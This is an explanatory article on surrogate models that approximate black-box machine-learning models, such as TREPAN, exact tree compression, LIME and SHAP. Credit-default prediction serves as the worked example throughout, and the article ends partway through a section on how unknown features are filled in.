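# Surrogate explanations of black-box models, with credit default as the example

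## What is a surrogate explanation, and what does the credit-default example say?

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that people read in place of a complicated one. To make one, someone feeds many inputs to a machine-learning model whose workings nobody can follow, records the outputs, and fits a second model to that record. The second model is small enough to read, such as a few if-then rules or a short list of weights. If its outputs come close to the original's, its rules describe how the original behaves. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave an example from lending, where the explanation of a credit model is that it rates people who are behind on their current credit as more likely to default on a new loan. This is a claim about the model, and it is easy to confuse with the separate claim that those people are in fact more likely to default.

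The word "surrogate" comes from engineering. An engineer choosing the shape of a wing may need a computer simulation of the airflow for every candidate shape, and a single run can take hours or days. It is faster to run the simulation a limited number of times, fit a quick approximation to the results and search the approximation instead. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) also calls these approximations "metamodels" and "emulators". An engineering surrogate has to be fast and close to the simulation, but it can itself be a neural network that no one can read, whereas a surrogate that serves as an explanation has to be readable. Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since the early 1990s, and the great majority of their methods for feedforward networks (in which data pass through the layers in one direction) train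 a surrogate of this kind, a simpler model fitted to the network's predictions, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023).

### How a lender predicts default

Before making a loan, a lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay it. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how American lenders turned this judgement into a calculation, a practice that large retail stores and finance companies began in the late 1950s. The model builder collects records of past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. Each record contains what the lender could see at the time of the application, such as outstanding balances and missed payments, and what happened afterwards. Lenders call an account in good standing a "good" and a defaulted one a "bad". Bads are scarce, and a traditional rule of thumb is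 to include at least 1,500 of them in the sample. A statistical procedure then selects the pieces of information, called features, that best separate the goods from the bads.

In the usual version, logistic regression, each feature contributes points and the points add up:

log (chance of repaying ÷ chance of defaulting) = constant + points for feature 1 + points for feature 2 + …

An applicant with no missed payments gets more points than one with three. A typical model uses eight to fifteen features. The builder tests the model on a hold-out sample of past loans that weren't used to fit it, then rescales its output into a familiar score. The most common version of the FICO score, which most American mortgage lenders were using by 2007, runs from 300 to 850. Payment history counts the most, and Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, attributed about 35 per cent of the score's predictive accuracy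 to it.

The model predicts an applicant's chance of default, and the lender chooses a cut-off above which it refuses the loan. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, an applicant at 9 per cent gets the loan and an applicant at 11 per cent does not. A more cautious lender using the same model with a cut-off of 5 per cent refuses both. The Federal Reserve notes that there is no universal threshold because lenders differ in how much risk they will bear.

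A lender also cannot know from the score what a particular borrower will do. The CFPB's *What is a credit score?*, a page from the US consumer-finance regulator, defines a score as a prediction of credit behaviour, and predictions can be wrong. According to Fair Isaac's figures, about 40 per cent of new accounts went bad among people with scores below 520. That is a very high rate for a lender, but most of those accounts did not go bad.

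### Black boxes and the models that stand in for them

Anyone can follow a table of points if the lender will show it. Many other models are too complicated to follow even when they are open to inspection. A random forest, for instance, combines the predictions of many decision trees, and no one can hold them all in mind. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary. Some models are both. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in May 2019, so other writers cite it as Rudin (2019).) Her example of a model that is secret but not complicated is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score the risk of rearrest. Its documentation indicates that people could follow the calculation if the company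 published it. A ten-line credit scorecard in a bank's private files is also a black box to the applicant, because the applicant can't see it.

Building a surrogate requires querying the black box, which means giving it inputs and recording its outputs. A bank can query its own random forest as often as it likes, but an outsider may have no way to query a proprietary model, as Rudin points out. Without those outputs, the outsider has no data to fit a surrogate to.

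An interpretable model is one whose own calculation people can follow. Rudin gives no general definition, because the answer varies by field, but she says that the designer usually constrains the model's form, for example by using very few features or by allowing predicted risk only to rise as missed payments rise. She cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, which makes even a fifteen-feature scorecard hard to follow. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, is stricter and would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and regressions with very few terms, if for anything. Rudin advises using an interpretable model for the decision itself.

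If the lender has not done that, the only option left is a post-hoc explanation, which someone produces after training with a tool separate from the model. For example, an analyst can change one feature and see how the output changes, or look for the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. Unlike these methods, a surrogate is itself a model and can give a prediction for any applicant within its range.

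A surrogate also differs from an ordinary small model in its training data. An analyst trains an ordinary decision tree for credit on the features of past applicants and whether each one repaid or defaulted. To train a surrogate, the analyst replaces those outcomes with the black box's predictions. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure "oracle coaching", the oracle being the black box. Repayment records affect the surrogate only through what the black box learned from them.

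Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the black box's outputs. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs agree with what actually happened. Suppose the black box predicted the outcome correctly for 800 of 1,000 past loans, and the surrogate gives the same answer as the black box for 950 of them. The surrogate's fidelity is 95 per cent. Its accuracy could be as low as 75 per cent, if the black box was right on all 50 loans where they disagree, or as high as 85 per cent, if it was wrong on all 50. A surrogate could also have perfect fidelity to a worthless model. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses both "accuracy" and "fidelity" to mean agreement with the black box.

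The fidelity a simple model can reach depends on the range of cases it has to cover. A global surrogate has to match the black box on all the cases the black box will be used for, while a local surrogate has to match it only near one case, such as a refused applicant and imaginary applicants who differ from her slightly. If the boundary between approvals and refusals is winding, a straight line can't follow all of it but can follow a short stretch quite well. However, a local surrogate for one applicant may be badly wrong about another whose circumstances are different.

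### Rudin's sentence, taken apart

Rudin writes that an explanation, as people most commonly use the word, is a separate model "supposed to replicate most of the behavior" of a black box. Because it is separate, the explanation can describe the black box incorrectly, whereas a model's own formula is always an accurate description of that model. The explanation is meant to match most of the black box's outputs for given inputs, but not necessarily the steps that produce them. Rudin argues that a complete match would make the black box unnecessary.

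In Rudin's credit example, the black box "says" that people who have been delinquent, meaning behind on payments for credit they already have, are more likely to default on a new loan. Strictly speaking, this is something a person might read off a surrogate, not a surrogate itself. A very simple surrogate could have a single rule that predicts a 24 per cent chance of default if the applicant is behind on any account and 6 per cent otherwise. (The numbers are invented.) Put into words, that rule is much like Rudin's sentence.

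The explanation in the credit-default example describes the black box's outputs. Without the opening words, which attribute the statement to the black box, it would be a claim that delinquent people default more often. An analyst can check the claim about the model by querying it with applicants who are behind on payments and applicants who are not, then comparing the predictions, without involving any borrowers. Checking the claim about people requires lending them money and observing whether they default.

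Rudin's sentence describes a group, so it doesn't tell us what the model predicts for a particular applicant. Someone who is a month behind on one card may still get a good prediction because of her long clean history. The sentence also doesn't tell us how else the group differs from other applicants. The Federal Reserve observes that the features bearing on credit risk are likely to correlate with one another, and people who have missed payments may well be close to their credit limits too. If they are, a model that used only the share of available credit each applicant had drawn would still give delinquent applicants worse predictions on average. Rudin's sentence would be true of that model, even though the model didn't use delinquency.

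These people's delinquency is already on record, but the model predicts default on a loan that does not yet exist. If the lender refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The meaning of "default" also depends on the training data. The FICO score ranks people by their chance of becoming seriously delinquent on any of their accounts, typically within 18 to 24 months, and the Fair Isaac figures above count an account as bad after ninety days of arrears or an event such as bankruptcy. A model trained on such records predicts those outcomes, even if its owner calls them "default".

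The example is easy to misread partly because both claims, the one about the model and the one about borrowers, are probably true. Lenders have found payment history to be the most useful thing they can know about an applicant, so a reader who takes a claim about the model as a claim about borrowers will usually come to no harm here. But suppose a clerical error swapped the labels on good and bad loans in the training data, and the model came to rate delinquent people as safer. A high-fidelity surrogate would reproduce this, and a sentence based on it would correctly describe the model, but a lender who took that sentence as a fact about borrowers would lose money. Rudin warns alongside her definition that "explanation" here refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and she considers the term misleading.

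Anyone who receives such a sentence can therefore ask whether the surrogate matches the black box's outputs. Comparing the two on fresh queries will answer that, without any access to the black box's internals. A separate question is whether the surrogate uses the same features in the same way. Agreement between outputs is not enough to show this. Mairhöfer and colleagues state that high similarity of predictions does not imply similar decision structures. For example, the one-rule surrogate might match the outputs of the model that used only drawn credit fairly well, while using a feature that the model never used.

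Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, notes that a simplified model in physics or economics usually has the same target as the full-scale model, some phenomenon in the world, whereas the target of a surrogate is another model. Even a surrogate that matches a credit model in every respect doesn't show whether the pattern it finds is true of borrowers, because the analyst removed the repayment records, which contain the evidence about them, before fitting it.

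## How is a simpler copy of a whole model built?

To make a global surrogate of a credit model, an analyst starts with a set of inputs, which may be records of past applicants or invented ones. She runs the black box on each input and trains a simple model to predict its outputs, ignoring any record of who repaid. She then runs both models on inputs she kept out of the training and counts how often they agree. Measuring agreement on the training inputs would overstate how well the surrogate copies the black box, because a large enough decision tree can match every training output by giving each input its own leaf (an endpoint where the tree gives its prediction).

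Building a simpler copy doesn't need special software. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for asking questions about explanations, uses a few lines of Python to fit a decision tree with at most three levels of questions to a neural network's predictions.

The analyst must decide whether to copy the predicted chances of default or only the lender's decisions. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance is above 10 per cent, it refuses applicants at 11 and at 60 per cent alike, and a surrogate trained only on decisions can't distinguish them. A surrogate trained on the predicted chances can, but matching a number is harder than matching a yes or no.

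Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the aim as a single formula:

minimise L(g, h) + λ · R(g), over all g in G

Here h is the black box, g is a candidate surrogate, and G is the family of simple models the analyst will accept, such as decision trees. L measures how far g's predictions differ from h's, and R measures how complicated g is, for example by counting its questions. The number λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the search picks whichever tree best matches h, however large. At a high enough λ, the best tree has no questions and gives everyone the same answer. The right λ depends on how much the reader can take in, so the formula can't determine it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the same objective and warns that surrogates with high fidelity often grow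 until they are hard to read.

Many analysts limit the copy's size directly instead of using λ. Mairhöfer and colleagues, who compared twelve ways of simplifying random forests on 67 benchmark datasets, generally required every leaf of a tree to hold at least a tenth of the training cases, which limits the tree to ten leaves and nine questions. None of the twelve methods was best on every measure. When the forest predicted a number, trees with a small linear formula in each leaf generally matched it most closely. When it predicted a class, the best overall results came from a method that extracts rules from the forest's own trees and scores them against the real outcomes. Someone who can only send queries can't use that method, but an ordinary decision tree trained on the forest's predictions was a reasonable alternative.

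### TREPAN

The best-known algorithm for this is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It turns a neural network into a decision tree, using only the network's outputs for given inputs and not its internals. In a survey of work combining networks with trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) credit TREPAN as the first algorithm of its type to use decision trees.

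TREPAN first uses the network to label all the training examples, then grows a tree. Its main advantage over an ordinary tree-growing program is that it doesn't run out of data. One of the datasets Craven and Shavlik used has 303 heart patients. After three or four questions, an ordinary program has only a few dozen patients on each branch from which to choose the next question. TREPAN generates more cases and uses the network to label them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases whenever it chooses a question. Each generated case has to fit the answers that lead to its place in the tree. On a branch for people who are behind on payments, for instance, every generated applicant is behind on payments. TREPAN draws the other values at random, one feature at a time, in roughly the proportions found in the training data.

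TREPAN can also split on whether at least m of n listed conditions are true, whereas an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. A lender's tree might test whether an applicant has at least two of the following: a missed payment, a credit card near its limit, and several recent applications for credit. To build such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others. With each addition, it either keeps m the same or raises it by one, looking for the version that best separates the classes predicted by the network.

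TREPAN also chooses which part of the tree to work on next. Each unfinished node gets a score:

score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree currently agrees with the network. Multiplying reach by one minus fidelity gives the share of all cases that arrive at the node and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. TREPAN expands the node where this share is highest.

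A node becomes a leaf when the queries give 95 per cent confidence that the network gives the same answer for at least 95 per cent of the cases there. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size set by the user, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

They tested TREPAN on four datasets: the heart patients, votes in the US Congress, and two collections of DNA sequences. For comparison, they trained two ordinary tree programs, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, directly on the data. C4.5 was a standard program of the time, and ID2-of-3 uses the same m-of-n questions as TREPAN. All figures are for test cases not used in training.

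| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every dataset, the tree that TREPAN copied from the network predicted the real outcomes better than the trees trained on those outcomes, though the improvement on the promoter data was not statistically significant. The m-of-n questions can't fully explain TREPAN's advantage, because ID2-of-3 also used them and reached only 74.6 per cent on the heart data. A more likely explanation is that TREPAN had an unlimited supply of labelled cases, while the other two methods had very few.

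The copies were also small. On the protein-coding data, the C4.5 tree needed 155 questions and the TREPAN tree needed 10. Part of the difference is that TREPAN can combine several conditions into one question, but its tree was still smaller when each condition was counted separately, with 36 against 155. By that count, the C4.5 trees for the other three datasets were either close in size to TREPAN's or smaller. Craven and Shavlik measured size because they had no good way to measure whether people could understand a tree.

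In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) later applied TREPAN to groups of networks, a network that predicted exchange rates, and one that controlled elevators. According to Li and colleagues, the m-of-n questions became awkward on problems with many features, and several later programs went back to ordinary questions.

### An invented lender

Suppose a bank's black box has decided on 1,000 applicants. It refused 170 of the 200 who are delinquent and 50 of the other 800. An analyst wants a small decision tree that makes nearly the same decisions.

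The obvious first question is whether the applicant is delinquent. Tree 1 asks only that, and refuses everyone who is. It differs from the black box on the 30 delinquent applicants whom the black box approves and on the 50 others whom it refuses. The scores are:

- delinquent: 0.2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03
- not delinquent: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9375) = 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.05

The tree disagrees with the model on 15 per cent of the delinquent group and about 6 per cent of the others. But there are four times as many others, so they account for more of the total disagreement, and TREPAN expands their node.

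It now looks for a question that picks out the 50 refusals among the 800. Perhaps the best single condition is a high balance on credit cards. Adding a second condition and raising m to two gives the question "both high card balances and many recent applications?" This holds for 50 people, 38 of whom the black box refuses. It fails for 750, of whom the black box refuses 12. Tree 2 therefore refuses everyone who is delinquent and also those 50:

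- If the applicant is delinquent, refuse.
- Otherwise, if she has both high card balances and many recent applications, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

TREPAN would probably not split the group of 750 further, since the black box approves 98.4 per cent of them and the stopping rule requires only 95 per cent. It would split the delinquent node next, because that node scores 0.03 and the group of 50 scores only 0.012.

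Whether Tree 2 is better than Tree 1 depends on λ. Tree 2 disagrees with the black box on 54 applicants, down from 80 for Tree 1, and the difference is 2.6 per cent of all applicants. If R is the number of questions, Tree 2 has one more, so it is better if λ is below 0.026. The analyst has to decide whether matching the black box on another 26 applicants in every 1,000 is worth one more question. If R is the number of conditions, as in one of Craven and Shavlik's measures, Tree 2 has two more, so λ has to be below 0.013.

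The layout of a tree is partly arbitrary too. Putting the questions about balances and applications before the one about delinquency would give a different tree that refuses exactly the same people. McTavish, Seltzer and Donnelly (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, start from the fact that many different trees can have the same boundary between classes, and give methods for reducing each one to its smallest equivalent form. The order of questions in Tree 2 therefore doesn't show that the black box considers delinquency first.

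### A bank copies its mortgage model

The Spanish bank BBVA had a real version of the invented lender's problem. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2018) used data on 1,328 mortgages that the bank had granted in Mexico to new clients, who had applied in 2015. Borrowers repaid 1,025 of the loans and defaulted on the other 23 per cent. The bank had 19 financial attributes for each loan.

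The researchers kept a fifth of the loans for testing and trained gradient-boosted trees on the rest. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the combined model is hard to read. This black box was right on 79 per cent of the test loans. To copy it, the researchers generated a million imaginary applicants by drawing values uniformly across the range of each attribute, labelled them with the black box's predictions, and trained a single decision tree on the labelled data. Over 100 runs, the copy's average accuracy on the real test loans was 73.9 per cent.

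They also copied a more traditional system, in which an analyst combines the raw attributes into new variables and feeds those to a logistic regression. People can read the regression, but its inputs are hard to interpret. The copy was a tree that predicted the decision directly from the raw attributes, which removed that difficulty, but accuracy fell from 77 per cent to 71.

The paper concludes that copies keep the performance of the originals, which seems generous when the copy lost five or six percentage points of accuracy. A baseline that predicts repayment for everyone would be right 77 per cent of the time, since 77 per cent of the borrowers repaid. In a test set of some 266 loans, the boosted trees got about five more right than this baseline, and the copy got about nine fewer. The baseline would never catch a default, however, so accuracy isn't the only measure that matters. Still,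 the study is better evidence that a bank can carry out the procedure than that the copy is good enough to rely on. It also doesn't report how often the copy agreed with the boosted trees, and the two accuracies are compatible with an agreement rate anywhere from about 53 to 95 per cent.

The study also doesn't report the size of the tree, and the omission matters more than usual because the researchers set no limit on it. They reasoned that a limit would only make the copy worse. When a bank trains a model on real loans, it limits the model's size so that it doesn't fit accidents in the data, such as two similar borrowers of whom only one lost her job. The black box's answers contain no such accidents, because the same input always gets the same output. A large enough tree can therefore match all the training labels, and with enough imaginary applicants it should match the black box on other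 applicants too.

The argument holds for fidelity but ignores whether a person can read the tree. A tree grown to fit a million labelled points may have thousands of leaves. Anyone can follow a single applicant down it and list the questions along her path. But to learn how the model treats delinquent applicants in general, a reader would have to find every leaf that a delinquent applicant can reach and work out an average. An analyst would write a program for that, and the same program could have queried the black box directly. An unrestricted tree may therefore be too big to read, and without knowing the size of the BBVA copy, we can't tell whether it was.

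### Real applicants or imaginary ones

Unceta and colleagues deliberately used a million imaginary applicants. Most earlier work relabelled the original training data, sometimes adding to it, but they argue that depending on that data is unnecessary because the analyst can generate as many points as she likes. They concede that covering the space of possible inputs gets harder as the number of attributes grows. Even the coarsest division of their 19 attributes, each into "low" and "high", gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations, so a million points is fewer than two per combination on average.

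Uniform sampling also produces people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. TREPAN's method is somewhat better because it draws each feature's values in realistic proportions, but it still draws each feature separately, so it can produce the same 20-year-old. A surrogate tree trained on such inputs may use its few splits to match the model's predictions for impossible people.

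Real records avoid this. Training a surrogate doesn't require repayment outcomes, so the analyst can also use last week's applications and those the bank refused. But real records include few unusual applicants, so the surrogate may be badly wrong about the next one.

The choice of input distribution changes the surrogate itself as well as its quality. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes how Leo Breiman and Nong Shang posed the problem in 1996, which was to find the tree that best represents the model for a given probability distribution over the inputs. By that definition, the best surrogate for a black box depends on the population. In the invented example, suppose the analyst had kept the same black box but tossed a coin to decide whether each imaginary applicant was delinquent, and the black box had refused the same proportion of each group as before. The delinquent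 node would then score 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 and the other about 0.031, so TREPAN would expand the delinquent node first. If the tree had room for only one more question, that question would be about exceptions among delinquent applicants, and card balances and recent applications might never appear.

### Copying a forest exactly

If the black box is a collection of decision trees and the analyst can see inside it, she can build a single tree that expresses exactly the same function, without sampling. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) uses one such construction in a proof. The construction attaches a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on. Every path then passes through all the trees in turn and ends at a leaf that records their combined prediction. The drawback is that the single tree can be very large, since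 ten trees with eight leaves each produce up to 8¹⁰ leaves, which is over a billion.

Much of that is redundant. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, found a way to compute the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input. They use the fact that a forest contains a limited number of thresholds, such as "more than two missed payments". Together the thresholds cut the space of possible applicants into boxes, and within a box the forest's answer never changes. The algorithm then works out the depth of the best tree for any region made up of boxes:

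depth(region) = 0, if the forest gives every box in it the same answer

depth(region) = 1 + the larger of depth(left part) and depth(right part), for the cut that makes this smallest

It applies the rule to smaller and smaller regions, storing each result so that it never solves the same region twice.

On the FICO credit dataset, which has 10,459 records and 17 features, the researchers trained forests of ten small trees, with an average of 47 leaves in total per forest. A single tree that made exactly the same predictions as the forest had 71 leaves when they minimised its depth, and 39, fewer than the forest, when they minimised its number of leaves. The calculation took a fraction of a second.

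Results were much worse on other data. For a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, forests of about 61 leaves became single trees of 2,279 leaves. The smallest possible trees still had 890, and finding them took about 23 minutes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case, and this algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest on every input is NP-hard. A faster version of the algorithm keeps the exact match but doesn't try to find the smallest tree. Its trees had about 20 per cent more leaves on average, and it processed a dataset with 50 features in under a minute. All the forests in the main experiments had only ten trees, none more than three questions deep, whereas Mairhöfer and colleagues used forests of 500 trees, the default in their software.

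Many leaves of an exact tree cover inputs that never occur. Vidal and colleagues give the example of a patient who is both male and pregnant. The forest's prediction for such a patient is an accident of how its trees combine, but the exact tree has to reproduce it. When the researchers removed every question that had no training cases on one side, the FICO tree shrank to 16 leaves and the breast-cancer tree to 36, with almost no change in accuracy. However, the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest. It can differ for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, and that applicant might be the one asking for an explanation.

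### Better searches since 2025

Recent work has tried to recover part of that guarantee. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that removes trees from an ensemble and reweights the rest without changing any prediction. It looks for an input on which the smaller ensemble disagrees with the original, adds that input to its list of constraints, and repeats until it can find no more. In 2026 Yajima and Matsui limited the guarantee to inputs that resemble the data, which excludes impossible ones, and Akkerman and colleagues limited it further to inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. These limits allow a smaller ensemble, but it may still be too large for anyone to read. Other researchers compile forests into circuits or decision graphs, which are mainly for programs to analyse. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026)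 reports that one such compiler is 13 times as fast as an older one on average and produces graphs about three times as large.

Methods have also improved for analysts who can only send queries. TREPAN and ordinary tree programs are greedy, meaning that they pick the best question at each step and never reconsider it. Suppose a black box refuses people who have a short credit history or a large loan, but approves those who have both or neither. Each question on its own might not separate refusals from approvals at all, so a greedy program would have no reason to start with either. An optimal solver considers whole trees instead. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers written to find the best tree for real outcomes will work for surrogates without modification. These solvers used to be slow, but a 2025 method by Babbar and colleagues is much faster and gives nearly optimal trees. It searches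 exhaustively near the top of the tree and greedily near the bottom. Several studies have found that optimal trees predict real outcomes a few percentage points better than greedy ones. The gain in fidelity for a surrogate might be larger or smaller.

Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, do not use λ. Their program compares trees on simplicity and agreement with the black box. It discards any tree that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other, then returns several of those that remain. Trees 1 and 2 would both be kept, because the first is simpler and the second agrees more. A tree as simple as Tree 2 that disagreed with the black box on 60 applicants would be discarded, because Tree 2 disagrees on fewer. The user can see how much agreement each extra question adds and choose a tree.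 She can also tell the program which features she would prefer to see in an explanation.

The program spends half its time on a randomised search for good trees and the other half passing each tree to a logic solver, which either finds a slightly better one or proves that there is none nearby. An earlier tool could prove that its trees were the best of all, but on two of the four main test problems it produced nothing in 20 minutes. In the same time, the new program found at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally optimal. These were small cases, with six and eight features, neural networks of 28 hidden units as the black boxes, and trees of fewer than six questions.

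The tree is "optimal" only for the sample of queries. In one test the solver improved a tree's agreement from 0.916 to 0.918, which is about one query in a sample of roughly 435. For inputs outside the sample, Joshi and colleagues guarantee that the true agreement is within 0.25 of the measured figure, with 90 per cent probability. This is a worst-case bound and the real error is probably far smaller, but an analyst still has to test even an optimal tree on fresh inputs to know how well it matches the black box.

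## How is a single credit decision explained with a local surrogate?

Tree 2, the small copy of the invented bank's model, approves 12 people whom the black box refuses. If one of them asks why she was refused, Tree 2 can't explain it, because its rules would approve her. Adding questions until the tree reproduced her refusal might make it too long to read, but a local surrogate only has to match the black box for her and applicants much like her.

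A feature that matters across the whole population may not matter in her case, and vice versa, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* A model might rely heavily on delinquency in general, yet reject anyone who asks to borrow ten times their income, whether or not they are delinquent. The paper introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), probably the best-known way to build a local surrogate. "Model-agnostic" means it needs only the black box's outputs.

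### LIME

For one refused applicant, the procedure is:

1. Make several thousand variations on her record by changing features at random. One imaginary applicant might have fewer missed payments, and another a larger loan.
2. Query the black box with each of them and record the predicted chance of default.
3. Give each imaginary applicant a weight, which is larger the closer he or she is to the real one.
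4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted applicants count the most.

The result is a short list of features, each with a number for how far it pushes the predicted risk up or down. Ribeiro and colleagues write the aim as:

minimise L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G

This is the objective for a global surrogate with weights added. As before, g is a candidate surrogate from the family G, here linear models, and L, the loss, measures its mismatch with the black box, now called f. Ω takes the place of λ · R as the penalty for complexity, x is the applicant's record, and πₓ is the set of weights. For linear models, the loss and the weights are:

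L = sum over all imaginary applicants z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the two records, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which limits g to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the model using only those features. With 5,000 imaginary applicants and a forest of 1,000 trees, this took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016.

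### How near is "near"?

The analyst has to choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation completely. LIME's default is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, or about 2.9 for a model with 15 features. At that width, an imaginary applicant at distance 2 gets a weight of 0.62, compared with about one ten-millionth at a width of 0.5. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that the default is too wide to count as local.

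Suppose a black box predicts these risks for an applicant with different numbers of credit cards, everything else being equal:

| Cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The applicant has five cards, and two correct linear fits to the same model lead to opposite explanations of their effect. A line fitted to four, five and six cards rises by 0.02 per card, so the explanation would be that her cards count against her. If the line is fitted to all six points with equal weight, it falls by about 0.03 per card, and the explanation would be that they count in her favour.

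*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that the sign of a coefficient can flip in this way as the width changes. It still recommends large widths, including the default, because all the coefficients shrink towards zero when the width is very small. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, saw this happen with a random forest trained on data about wines: three widths gave three different explanations of the same case, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. This is probably because LIME draws its samples from a wide area, so a narrow kernel gives almost none of them any weight. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats the width as a trade-off, since a narrower kernel tends to give a better local fit and a wider one tends to give more repeatable results. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is still no widely accepted rule for choosing the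 width.

Even with a fixed width, two runs of LIME can give different explanations, because each run draws new imaginary applicants. *S-LIME* (2021), a different paper from Gaudel's similarly named one, ran LIME 100 times on one patient in a breast-cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run. The five features LIME selected varied from run to run, and even the top three came out in different orders. Larger samples help, but finding out how large they need to be requires repeating the experiment. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), several of them at the credit bureau CRIF, proposed two measures of this instability in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* and tried them on credit-risk data. One measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the other measures whether they give each feature the same coefficient.

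### SHAP

LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to anything in particular. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a surrogate called SHAP whose numbers add up exactly to the applicant's prediction:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if its feature is known and 0 if it is unknown. The term φ₀ is the prediction when nothing is known about the applicant, and every other φ is the contribution of one feature.

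Take a model with two features and an applicant who is delinquent and has high card balances:

| What is known | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.14 |
| Delinquency only | 0.30 |
| High balances only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.42 |

Together the two facts raise the risk by 0.28, and the question is how to divide this between them. If delinquency becomes known first, it adds 0.16, and the balances then add 0.12. If the balances become known first, they add only 0.06, and delinquency adds 0.22. SHAP takes the average over the possible orders:

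- delinquency: (0.16 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.19
- high balances: (0.12 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.09

These sum to 0.28. The averaging comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. With M features, the contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Fifteen features have 32,768 such sets, counting those with i, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

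The order matters in the example because the features interact. Separately they add 0.16 and 0.06, a total of 0.22, and the remaining 0.06 appears only when both are present. SHAP gives half of it to each feature, so a reader who sees 0.19 and 0.09 can't tell that the features interact. This split also makes the surrogate slightly wrong about the middle rows of the table. With delinquency alone it gives 0.14 + 0.19 = 0.33, where the model gives 0.30, and with balances alone it gives 0.23, where the model gives 0.20.

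Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is a weighted linear fit, like LIME, with a particular choice of weights. The rows "neither" and "both" get infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match them exactly. In the example, this fixes φ₀ at 0.14 and the sum of the contributions at 0.28. Least squares then spreads the unavoidable error over the other two rows, 0.03 each, which again gives contributions of 0.19 and 0.09.

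The main argument for these weights is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee require that the surrogate match the black box for the applicant herself, that missing features contribute nothing, and that a feature's contribution never fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Only one additive surrogate meets all three conditions, and LIME with its usual weights does not produce it. The theorem takes the four numbers in the table as given, but the three that involve unknown features must be obtained separately.

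### What is an unknown feature?

A credit model usually needs a value for every feature. To find what it predicts when only delinquency is known, the analyst has to fill in values for the balances. Different ways of choosing those values can give different predictions.

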